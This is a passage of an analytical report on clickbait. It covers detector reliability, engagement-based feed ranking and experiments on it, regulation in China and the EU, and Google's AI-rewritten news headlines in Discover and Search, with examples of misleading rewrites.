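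Potthast and Hagen assume that clickbait works. Molina, Sundar and colleagues (2021) doubted this in *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?*, because earlier studies had found that people do not reliably click more on headlines that detectors label as clickbait. Clickbait did not make people more curious in either of their first two studies. Three machine-learning models had classified the headlines used in the first study.

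According to Penn State, where some of the researchers worked, they suggested that clickbait may have become so common that it no longer stands out, or that press coverage may have made people wary of it. Either explanation would fit the decline in Upworthy's click-through rates.

Another explanation is that the label "clickbait" covers features with opposite effects. Molina and colleagues note that detectors look for lists and questions, among other things. In Upworthy's tests, numerals raised click-through rates and questions lowered them. *Click me…!*, a study of more than 4,400 Facebook posts from ten news sources, found that common clickbait phrases and unusual punctuation were associated with more likes, shares and comments, and other clickbait features with fewer. The average effect of all these features could easily be near zero even though some work well.

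Being curious about a headline in a study also differs from clicking on it on a busy page. The findings are good evidence that headlines a detector labels clickbait don't always attract readers, but weaker evidence against particular techniques. Upworthy's tests, in which vaguer headlines often won, are still better evidence on whether withholding information attracts clicks.

### Counting with an unreliable detector

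In their last study, Molina and colleagues ran four detectors on headlines with known share counts. The detectors agreed on only 47% of the headlines. Four programs that each flagged a quarter of the headlines at random would agree on about 32%.

This disagreement affects every estimate of how common clickbait is. Even if all the unanimous verdicts were correct, the other 53% would still be disputed, so the true share of clickbait could lie anywhere in a range 53 percentage points wide. A researcher who used only one of the detectors would get a single number and wouldn't see that range.

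A detector's errors also distort comparisons between publishers. The share of headlines it flags is:

flagged share = r × s + f × (1 − s)

Here s is the true share of clickbait, r is the detector's recall, and f is the share of ordinary headlines it wrongly flags. Zingel's results imply that r is 65% and f is about 8%. The table applies those rates to three imaginary publishers with 1,000 headlines each.

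| True share of clickbait | Flagged correctly | Flagged by mistake | Share the detector reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 76 | 11% |
| 24% | 156 | 61 | 22% |
| 50% | 325 | 40 | 37% |

The publisher with the most clickbait has ten times as much as the one with the least, but the detector reports a little over three times as much. Most of the headlines it flags at the publisher with the least clickbait are false alarms. A researcher who knows r and f can solve the formula for s and correct the figures, but the two rates may differ between publishers.

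Trends over time are even harder to measure. If Facebook penalises "you'll never believe" and publishers switch to a new phrase in response, an old detector will detect less clickbait even if headlines leave out just as much information as before.

Even with human labels, the amount of clickbait counted depends on where the judges set the threshold. About a quarter of the challenge's training tweets counted as clickbait, as did 767 of the 2,992 tweets in the earlier collection published by the research group Webis. Both counts set the threshold in the middle of a continuum, so including tweets that people rated "slightly" clickbaiting would raise the share. The German study's 21% limit depends on the same choice, since its researchers also used machine learning to decide which posts were clickbait.

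### China's rule on exaggerated titles

In China the same judgement has legal consequences. The Cyberspace Administration of China's Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem, which took effect on 1 March 2020, list types of "negative" content, starting with exaggerated titles that seriously fail to match the content.

The rule is a partial ban. The provisions forbid people to publish illegal content, such as material that endangers national security, but they require producers and platforms only to take measures to "guard against and resist" negative content. They also bar platforms from displaying negative content in prominent places, including home pages, pop-up windows and lists of trending searches. The regulator can warn a platform that breaks this rule and order it to make corrections, and in serious cases can make it suspend updates.

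The rule covers exaggeration but not withholding. A headline that says "this city" instead of naming the city still matches an article about a city. Exaggeration is also harder for software to detect than withholding, and the rule requires judging whether a mismatch is "serious". A platform with millions of posts a day can't have people judge each one, and if it fears a penalty, it has good reason to demote doubtful headlines along with the clear cases.

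## Social media feeds ranked by predicted engagement

A clickbait filter changes the order of a feed that other software has already ranked. On most large platforms, that ranking depends on predictions of what each user will do with each post, such as clicking, liking, commenting or sharing. Publishers that rely on the feed for readers have a reason to write posts that score well, even if they have never used a headline scorer.

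Platforms rank posts because they have far more than anyone could read. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* puts the number of new posts on X, formerly Twitter, at about 400 million a day, of which a user reads a few hundred. The software removes illegal posts, picks a set of candidates for each user and ranks them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) explains that in April 2023 Twitter's software ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of action, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

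### One score from many predictions

A simple way to combine such predictions is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability that the user will take the first action, such as liking the post, and w₁ is the number of points the platform gives that action. Models learn to predict the probabilities from past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights.

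Suppose two news outlets post about the same nurses' strike. One headline is "What the nurses' pay offer means, line by line", and the other is "Minister tells striking nurses to grow up". The table shows invented predictions per 1,000 impressions and the scores they produce with two sets of weights.

| | Pay offer | Minister |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 60 | 30 |
| Likes | 40 | 10 |
| Emoji reactions | 4 | 20 |
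| Comments | 2 | 12 |
| Score with 1 point for every action | 106 | 72 |
| Score with 0 for a click, 1 for a like, 5 for a reaction and 30 for a comment | 120 | 470 |

The pay-offer post ranks first with equal weights. With the second set of weights, which resembles the points Facebook used in 2018, the minister post scores nearly four times as high, although readers would behave the same as before.

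Posts with higher scores get more impressions. If the feed shows the minister post 40,000 times and the pay-offer post 10,000 times, the minister post gets 1,200 clicks and the pay-offer post gets 600, even though the pay-offer headline draws twice as many clicks per impression. A headline test on the publisher's own site would favour the pay-offer wording, but an editor who looked only at how many readers came from social media would favour the minister wording.

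Ranking by predicted engagement favors the kinds of posts people comment on and share. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about their political opponents, and that mentioning opponents predicted sharing much more strongly than emotional language did. A feed that weights shares heavily therefore gives political publishers a reason to write about the other side.

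### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change its News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming videos and other professional content was bad for people's well-being, and said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

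Facebook gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. It then adjusted the points based on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. CNN reported from an internal note that staff had built the first version in little more than a month. Facebook replied that it had tested several versions, and that this was not a "sea change" because it had already been counting likes, comments and shares.

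Publishers lost traffic, as Facebook had warned they might. In the first half of 2018, BuzzFeed's traffic was 13% lower than in the previous six months, ABC News's was 12% lower and Breitbart's 46% lower. Some posts still spread widely by starting arguments. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the success of his own company's post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it. The points that Hagey and Horwitz list are the same for angry comments as for friendly ones. If all 16,000 counted as significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes.

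Peretti was not neutral, since BuzzFeed had built its business on Facebook traffic, but Facebook's own researchers reached a similar view. They found that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage and sensationalism, and that false, toxic and violent material was unusually common among reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the change. Nieman Lab describes a 2019 report which found that articles on divisive subjects such as abortion, religion and guns had become more prominent, and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages.

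These accounts are good evidence that people who wrote for Facebook thought it rewarded anger, and that some of them acted on that belief. They are weaker evidence of how much the news changed, because none compares how headlines changed after 2018 at publishers that depended on Facebook and at publishers that didn't, and American politics was growing more hostile anyway.

In spring 2020, Facebook reduced a boost for posts about civic matters and health that depended on how many comments and reshares it expected a post to get as people passed it on. Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend this to other subjects if that would noticeably reduce MSI. By September 2020 Facebook had also cut the value of an emoji reaction to between zero and two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. In the example, the minister post would still beat the pay-offer post by 370 to 100 even if reactions earned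 no points, because most of its score comes from comments.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with two alternatives. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets the ranked feed would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. This chronological feed reflects whom people chose to follow, so differences between the two feeds show what the ranking added. The participants then rated all the tweets, in random order, for the emotions expressed and for hostility towards the rater's political opponents or allies. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

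| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

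A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average tweet in the ranked feed angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological one. For hostility, the figure is about 59%.

Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. Users slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed. This suggests that people engage with some political posts they would rather not see.

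For the second comparison, Milli and colleagues sorted about 20 tweets for each person by whether that person wanted to see tweets like them, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less hostile than the engagement-ranked one, but also more one-sided. Nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Favoring the less hostile tweet when two were equally wanted largely avoided this problem. A platform that relies on surveys may therefore still need a separate rule about hostile posts.

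The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the study included all kinds of tweets, not just news. It also captured a single moment. If people had already learned to write angrier tweets because the ranking favoured them, those tweets would appear in the chronological feed too, and the comparison would understate the ranking's influence. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the feeds of 715 American users after Twitter became X. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, they attribute the mismatch between the feed and users' stated values to conflicts in what people engage with.

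### Experiments on people's own feeds

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested whether a chronological feed makes people less hostile than a ranked one, which may show them angrier posts. During the 2020 US election, they moved randomly chosen volunteers on Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed for three months, in a project that academics ran jointly with Meta, which owns both platforms. The change had no significant effect on *affective polarisation*, meaning how much people dislike the other party compared with their own. It also did not significantly change their political knowledge or how far apart they were on issues.

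Switching to a chronological feed cut uncivil posts on Facebook by 43%, but it raised political content by 15.2% and content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). People with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the switch reduced time spent by about a fifth.

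Another experiment in the project removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Facebook staff had blamed reshares in internal memos for spreading falsehood and anger, but removing them did not significantly affect polarisation. It cut the political news in people's feeds by more than half, and they knew less about the news because reshares had also brought them a lot of reliable reporting.

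*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, run on X in 2023 without the company's involvement. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed. Affective polarisation again did not change significantly. But people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no such effect.

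In the same data, news outlets wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11% of those in the ranked feed, while entertainment accounts wrote 42% and 52% respectively. A news outlet on X therefore competes for space with comedians and activists as well as with other newspapers, which could push it to write more like the comedians and activists.

More recent experiments have targeted particular kinds of posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts down some users' feeds and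 added more of them to other users' feeds.

On a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. But the effects are in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. Seeing fewer or more of the posts had no measurable effect on how much people used X.

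*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit over the six months around the 2024 US election. The 9,386 participants used either the normal feeds or one of the alternatives. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The rise on X means that its existing ranking was not the best one for keeping people there, so a platform may be able to reduce hostility without losing business.

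One of the five alternatives added posts from 95 credible news sources with varied political leanings, which made up as much as 15% of the feed. It was one of only two that significantly reduced polarisation on their own. But people in that group reported worse experiences on social media and did not know significantly more about the news. The reduction in polarisation is also less certain than the other results, because the researchers tested ten main outcomes and this one passed only the usual 5% threshold.

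### How the results fit together

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on hostility between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked to chronological | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked to chronological, and the reverse | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile political posts | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder |
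| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller |

The two experiments that found no effect replaced the whole ranking, which changed many things at once. On Facebook, the chronological feed had fewer uncivil posts but more political and untrustworthy ones, and the effects of these changes may have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues reranked only the posts they expected to cause hostility.

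Gauthier and colleagues offer a second explanation. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. Someone who later switches the ranking off still follows the accounts it led them to, so a chronological feed does not return people to where they were before. The experiment can't confirm that this explains the difference, because people who had originally chosen the chronological feed may react differently.

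The control group in the Facebook experiment may also have been unusual. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the normal feed, which could have made it less inflammatory and narrowed the difference between the groups. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) lists other possibilities the researchers raised. Three months may be too short, and people on the chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked.

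The most important limitation of all four experiments, for headlines, is that they changed what some readers saw but not what publishers wrote. Suppose publishers respond to a feed's rewards by increasing the share of angry headlines from 20% to 30%, and the feed then favours those headlines, so that they make up 36% of what users see. Moving one user to a chronological feed would lower that user's share to 30%, but not to 20%, because publishers would still be writing for everyone else.

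The experiments therefore give good reason to doubt that switching off the ranking for a few months makes people much less hostile. They provide little evidence about Peretti's complaint that the ranking changed what publishers produced. To test that, a platform would have to change the ranking weights for everyone in some countries or regions but not in others, then compare what publishers in the two groups of places wrote.

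### Reading time and article quality

A platform could instead rank articles by reading time, but this would undervalue short articles that answer a question quickly, as the time signal in Facebook's clickbait filter does. Clicks and reading time don't always conflict. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long test of a new ranking at the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten*, in which a personalised recommendation determined 20% of each article's score. Readers clicked more and spent longer on the articles they opened. They also read a wider variety of articles, perhaps because the other 80% of the score kept the system close to the newspaper's existing ranking.

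Feeds could also rank articles by quality. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a study by Iizuka and colleagues (2021) of Japan's most popular news app. Experts and a set of rules sorted the articles by quality. Low-quality articles often had high click-through rates, but people were less likely to read them to the end.

Iizuka and colleagues then ran an experiment on a scale of millions, in which the app recommended only high-quality articles to one group. Advertisements shown to that group got more clicks, more conversions (people doing what the advertiser wanted) and more sales. Every type of advertisement improved except those for dating apps and cars, and the gain was not confined to readers with particular interests.

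This finding matters because publishers and platforms are usually said to chase clicks for advertising revenue. If good articles make readers more receptive to the advertisements around them, a company that maximises clicks on articles may be losing money. However, the finding comes from a single app. Ranking by quality would also give whoever defines quality considerable power over which publishers get seen, and a quality score would be subject to Goodhart's law too, becoming a less reliable measure once publishers tried to maximise it.

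Platforms already ask some users whether they want to see a post, and use the answers in their rankings. According to Milli and colleagues, experts from seven platforms agreed that using these answers can make people more likely to keep using a service. But few people answer surveys, so the models have far less data on what people want to see than on what they click, and rankings still depend mostly on predicted engagement.

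### The EU's Digital Services Act

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, apart from small companies, to explain the main criteria that determine what they recommend. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to also offer a version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling, meaning predictions from a user's personal data. A chronological feed is one way to comply. The Act does not ban ranking by engagement or specify which weights platforms must use.

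The option of a chronological feed can help only the people who use it. X already offered one in 2023, and 24% of Gauthier and colleagues' participants were using it when the study began. The experiments suggest that people who switch will spend less time on the platform, but not that they will see more reliable news.

The largest platforms must also assess every year whether their systems endanger public debate or elections, and act to reduce the risks they find, for example by changing how they rank posts. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

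The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, and in January 2025 it demanded internal documents about X's recommendation system. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act, but for other failings, including misleading "verified" badges and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. In January 2026 it extended its investigation of X's recommendations to cover the company's move to a system based on its AI model, Grok. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's design, including its highly personalised recommendations, was addictive and broke the law.

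In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam applied the rule on profiling to Meta. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, had sued because Facebook and Instagram made the feed that doesn't use profiling hard to find and switched users back to the one that does when they reopened the app. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep the user's choice.

None of these cases was about headlines. To show that a platform's weights made news more sensational, a regulator would need to know when the weights changed and how publishers' posts changed afterwards. Since October 2025, the act has let approved researchers request internal data on risks of this kind.

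## Google's AI-written headlines

Google has used AI to rewrite publishers' headlines in Discover, a feed that selects articles based on each user's searches and other activity. On many Android phones, people open it by swiping right from the home screen. Newsrooms that use AI to draft headlines can reject a bad suggestion, but publishers could not reject Google's.

### From experiment to feature

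The headlines developed from a feature that Google announced in October 2025. In *New AI-powered features help you connect with web content* (2025), the company described short AI previews of trending topics, with links to several sites, for Discover users in the United States, South Korea and India. Google said its tests showed that the previews made it easier to catch up on stories, but gave no figures.

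Sean Hollister, an editor at the technology site The Verge, reported in *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense* (2 December 2025) that Google was replacing publishers' headlines with AI-written ones of about four words. Google called this "a small UI experiment" that changed "the placement of existing headlines".

By 23 January 2026, Google was calling its AI headlines a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction", as Hollister (2026) reported in *Google won't stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*. Google denied rewriting anyone's headline, saying that each AI headline appeared above an overview of a topic and drew on several sites' coverage.

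The two statements are hard to reconcile, because no publisher had written headlines such as "Steam Machine price revealed". Perhaps "existing headlines" meant the AI headlines already on the October previews, which the experiment then made more prominent. Google declined to give Hollister an interview.

In March, The Verge reported that AI-written titles had also appeared in ordinary search results. Google called the test "small" and "narrow" but would not say how small, according to a passage quoted by the technology blogger John Gruber (2026). Google has changed titles in Search for years. Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It's Testing Them In Search* cites an analysis that found Google had altered 61% of more than 80,000 page titles. The older system reuses text from the page or from links to it, but one of the new titles contained a phrase that was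 not in the article.

Google later told Columbia Journalism Review that it had no plans to roll out the Search feature, according to *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026). (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means making pages easier to find in search results.) heise online's *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI* (2026) reports that Google had also said anything it launched from the test "would not be using a generative model". Google did not explain what it would use instead.

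### Four headlines, before and after

The first three examples in the table come from Discover and the last from Search.

| Publisher's headline | Google's headline | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Valve's new games machine "looks like a console, but don't expect it to be priced like one" | "Steam Machine price revealed" | Promises a fact that the article lacks |
| A Radeon card "Outsells The Entire NVIDIA RTX 50 Series On Popular German Retailer" | "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" | Shortening that exaggerates |
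| "How Microsoft's developers are using AI" | "Microsoft developers using AI" | Shortening that removes the point |
| A reviewer on the "cheat on everything" AI tool: "it didn't help me cheat on anything" | "'Cheat on everything' AI tool" | Withholds the verdict |

The Steam Machine headline is the most misleading of the four. Ars Technica's original headline was a warning not to expect the machine to be priced like a console, and Valve had not announced a price. Google's version exaggerated, whatever the cause, by keeping the subject and adding "revealed", so anyone who opened the article for the figure would be disappointed. On 26 December, more than three weeks after Hollister's first report, Discover showed him the headline "Steam Machine price & HDMI details emerge", although those details had still not emerged.

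The headline "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" is nearly true. For one week, a single German shop sold more AMD graphics cards than Nvidia ones. Without the shop or the word "outsells", the headline sounds as though AMD has built a faster card. This exaggeration looks like the result of careless shortening. "AMD outsells Nvidia at German retailer" is only two words longer.

The Microsoft headline has the opposite problem. Nobody would be surprised that Microsoft's developers use AI, and the article was about how they use it. The Search title omits the most useful finding of a review, that the tool had failed. As heise online points out, the title could pass for marketing for the tool.

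Shortening can't explain every error. One Discover headline, "US reverses foreign drone ban", linked to a PCMag article that said this was false. The article also warned that other outlets had published misleading headlines about the decision. If Google's model combines coverage from several sites, as the company says, it may have picked up the mistake from one of those outlets.

Some of the rewrites were accurate. "Origami model wins prize" is true, though the publisher's headline also said that the winner was 14 and that the origami could hold 10,000 times its own weight.

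### The rules for everyone else

Google has its own rules against misleading headlines. Its *Discover content policies* forbid preview content that misleads people into engaging with it by "promising details which aren't reflected in the underlying content". Google may remove an article that breaks the rules and exclude a site from Discover for repeated or serious violations. It has enforced these rules, and according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Issues Manual Actions Over Google Discover Policy Violations*, one consultant said that seven publishers he knew of had received notices on the same day, all over catchy headlines.

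Google has advised publishers against both kinds of clickbait. In an earlier version of its Discover advice, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Discover Help Document Updated With E-A-T Mentions & More*, it warned against exaggerated details in titles and against "withholding crucial information required to understand what the content is about". In February 2026 it announced an update to Discover's ranking that it said would reduce sensational content and clickbait (Google, 2026). It revised its advice at the same time and now tells publishers to "Avoid clickbait and similar tactics to artificially inflate engagement", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Revises Discover Guidelines Alongside Core Update*.

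The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* argues that the AI headlines break these rules. That seems right for "Steam Machine price revealed", which promised a detail that the Ars Technica article didn't contain. "Microsoft developers using AI" is merely dull, so it doesn't break any rule against clickbait.

Google also misses some clickbait written by people. Hollister found that Discover had kept Screen Rant's headline about a free download of *Star Wars Outlaws* "Available For Less Than 24 Hours". The article was about a giveaway of one copy, open only to people in the UK.

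### Control, blame and traffic

Publishers object first to losing control. Hollister compares Google to a bookshop that replaces the covers of the books it displays. Shelby Blackley, who manages SEO at The Athletic, told Columbia Journalism Review that it felt "like all control is being taken away". Google replies that it is labelling a topic, not an article. This is partly convincing, because a group of stories from a dozen sites needs its own title. It is less convincing when the card leads to only one story, which Columbia Journalism Review says often happens.

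The second objection is that readers will blame the publisher for Google's mistakes. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) explains that a trending-topic card shows up to three outlets' icons, a label such as "Android Authority +11", and a large picture from the first outlet. Tapping the headline opens Google's AI summary, but tapping the picture opens that outlet's article. The card lacks the "Follow" button that a publisher's own card has, but few people would notice the difference. In December, readers saw the notice that the text was "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes" only after tapping "See more".

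With that design, readers could easily think Ars Technica had promised a price. But the publishers have offered no survey showing how many readers make this mistake or whether it lowers their trust in the outlet.

The third objection concerns traffic. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis of more than 400 publishers in which Discover's share of their visits from Google had risen from 37% to about 68%. A publisher can therefore lose much of its audience when Discover changes. *Google now prioritising Youtube and X over publishers on Discover* (Ponsford, 2026) reports the analytics company Marfeel's finding that AI summaries promoting YouTube videos filled 51% of the feed in the United States, Brazil and Mexico. In the United States, 77% of these summaries led to a click on YouTube instead of a publisher's site.

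Those figures are about summaries and where Google places them, so they don't show whether a rewritten headline brings a publisher more or fewer readers than the original would have. The effect could differ for Google and the publisher even on the same card, because tapping the AI headline opens Google's page, and the publisher gets a visit only if the reader continues to its site.

Hollister and his colleagues are also parties to the dispute. The Verge sells subscriptions partly because it expects less traffic from Google, and Hollister discloses that its parent company, Vox Media, is suing Google over advertising technology. These interests are a reason not to treat his selection of headlines as typical, but not to doubt the headlines themselves, which anyone can compare with the articles.

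### Opting out

In the clearest regulatory action so far, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google on 3 June 2026 to give publishers "effective controls" over the use of their content in generative AI (*Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that publishers can opt out without losing their place in search rankings, and that Google will extend the controls to other countries. According to the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS (2026), the opt-out also covers Discover, and Google has nine months, until March 2027, to make all the changes.

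The order covers AI features in general, and it is uncertain how much it will help with headlines. A publisher that opts out should be able to keep its articles out of AI overviews, so they would not appear under the overviews' headlines. But Google could still show an overview of the same story based on other outlets' reporting, in space that the publisher's own article might have filled. A control over generative AI also might not apply to title changes in Search if Google makes them without a generative model, as it said it would.

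Legal action by publishers has had less effect. In March 2026 an American judge dismissed an antitrust suit in which two small news publishers accused Google of having become the country's largest news publisher. The European Union opened an antitrust investigation into Google's AI search features in 2025. Neither case is specifically about headlines. Other publishers are working with Google, and 400 publications had joined its News AI pilot program by October 2026, according to Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot program* (2026).

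Google has meanwhile continued to add AI to Discover. In September it was testing a "Dive deeper" button that opens an AI overview instead of the publisher's page, as Sharma (2026) describes in *Google Discover now wants you to read and see less of the actual internet*. According to Southern (2026), in *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About*, an internal roadmap describes a feed that could tell people about events that no one has yet covered, so there would be no publisher's headline to replace.

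### Did Google optimise the headlines for clicks?

Google has confirmed that AI writes the headlines, and that a language model wrote the title in the Search test. It has not said whether clicks played any part, and no public source shows what Google trained its headline model to do or how the model chooses one headline over another.

The nearest thing to evidence that Google trained a model on engagement is its statement that the Search test was aimed at matching titles to people's queries and "facilitating engagement with web content". That describes the test's purpose, but a company can hope for more engagement without training a model on it. Headlines such as "BG3 players exploit children" also look like attempts to shock. The original PC Gamer article was about players of the video game *Baldur's Gate 3* who had found a way to build an army of unkillable children.

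Many of the other headlines don't fit that theory well. Discover turned a Verge article about how a new kind of screen makes text sharper into "New OLED Gaming Monitors Debut". The origami headline lost both of its numbers, although numerals raised click-through rates at Upworthy and *The Washington Post*. A model trained on headline tests, like those that learned to overuse "shocking", would probably have kept them. It seems likelier that the model had to fit each story into about four words and nobody checked the result, which could easily produce both the dull headlines and the false ones.

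Clicks could still have influenced the headlines at a later stage, without being part of the model's training. Google told Columbia Journalism Review that it runs tens of thousands of experiments on live traffic each year. It could have tried several lengths or styles of headline and kept the one that got the most taps.

### What "user satisfaction" could mean

Google has not published how it measured user satisfaction, as heise online notes. The phrase could refer to several measures, and a misleading headline could score well on most of them.

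| Possible measure | How "Steam Machine price revealed" could score well |
|---|---|
| Taps on the card | People want to know the price |
| Time spent in Discover | People read Google's summary looking for the price |
| A survey of everyone who saw the card | Most people never find out that the headline is false |
| How often people return to Discover | One bad headline rarely changes a habit |

Suppose 1,000 people see the card, and 50 open the article and are annoyed to find no price. If all 1,000 are asked in a survey whether they are satisfied, the other 950, or 95%, have no reason to complain about the headline. Many of them may now believe that Valve has announced a price, and they would be counted as satisfied.

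Google's claim was also about the whole feature, which includes the overview, the picture and the links. People may like having several outlets' stories in one place and put up with the headline. To measure the headline's effect, Google would have to keep everything else on the card the same and randomly show some users an AI headline and others a publisher's. It could then compare how often people clicked, how soon they came back from the article, and whether those who had seen only the headline could correctly say what had happened.

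Outsiders could measure accuracy without Google's help. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) did this for the AI answers in Search. It checked 98,020 claims against the pages Google cited and found that those pages did not support 11.0% of them. A similar audit of Discover would need a random sample of cards, since journalists noticed the known examples because they were bad. If about one headline in ten were misleading, about 860 cards would be enough to estimate the rate to within two percentage points.

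An audit like that would show how often the headlines mislead but not why. Researchers could get some indication by asking an ordinary language model to shorten the same stories to the same length, then running both sets of headlines through a headline scorer. If Google's headlines consistently had higher predicted click-through rates, that would suggest that clicks had influenced them. Proof would require Google's records of what it rewarded the model for and which results led Google to keep the feature.

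## Changes in headlines over time and their effects on readers

Headlines have changed a good deal over the past two decades. American headlines became more negative and emotional between 2000 and 2019, and headlines in English-language news around the world became longer and more conversational. It is much harder to show that choosing headlines by clicks caused these changes, or that the changes have harmed readers.

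### Twenty years of American headlines

*Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* (Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt, 2022) covers 23 million headlines that 47 popular American outlets published between 2000 and 2019. One language model classified each headline as positive or negative, and another classified it as neutral or as expressing a particular emotion.

| Label | Change in share of headlines, 2000 to 2019 |
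|---|---|
| Fear | +150% |
| Anger | +104% |
| Sadness | +54% |
| Disgust | +29% |
| Neutral | −30% |

These are relative changes, so a 150% rise could take fearful headlines from 2% of the total to 5%, or from 10% to 25%. Rozado and colleagues also report that average sentiment fell by 314%, which is even harder to interpret because the average can be positive or negative. Sentiment would fall by 314% if it went from 0.10 to −0.214 or from 0.010 to −0.0214, but the first change is ten times as large.

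The emotion labels are not very reliable. The model agreed with human labels 39% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and people agreed with one another only 36% of the time. The positive and negative labels are more reliable. On those, the model agreed with people 75% of the time, and people agreed with one another 80% of the time. Rozado and colleagues argue that errors on single headlines average out over hundreds of thousands of headlines a year. In their simulations, the model failed to recover a known trend with 100 headlines a year but recovered it with 10,000 for every emotion except surprise, which the researchers dropped.

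Averaging removes only random errors, though. If the model labels every headline that mentions terrorism as fearful, measured fear will be higher in years with more terrorism, even if editors write about it as calmly as before.

*The Huffington Post* and Breitbart did not exist in 2000, but the arrival of new outlets can't explain the trend, because the 18 outlets with headlines from every year showed similar changes. Right-leaning outlets were more negative than left-leaning ones throughout, and both groups became more negative.

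### Longer and more like Upworthy

Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *The evolution of online news headlines*, studied about 40 million headlines. About nine million, going back to the early 2000s, came from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *The Times of India* and the Australian broadcaster ABC. The rest came from a collection of articles from 20 countries, gathered through Google News since 2010. The researchers measured features that earlier work had linked to clickbait or to clicks, and compared them with the same features in Upworthy's headlines and in more than two million titles of scientific papers.

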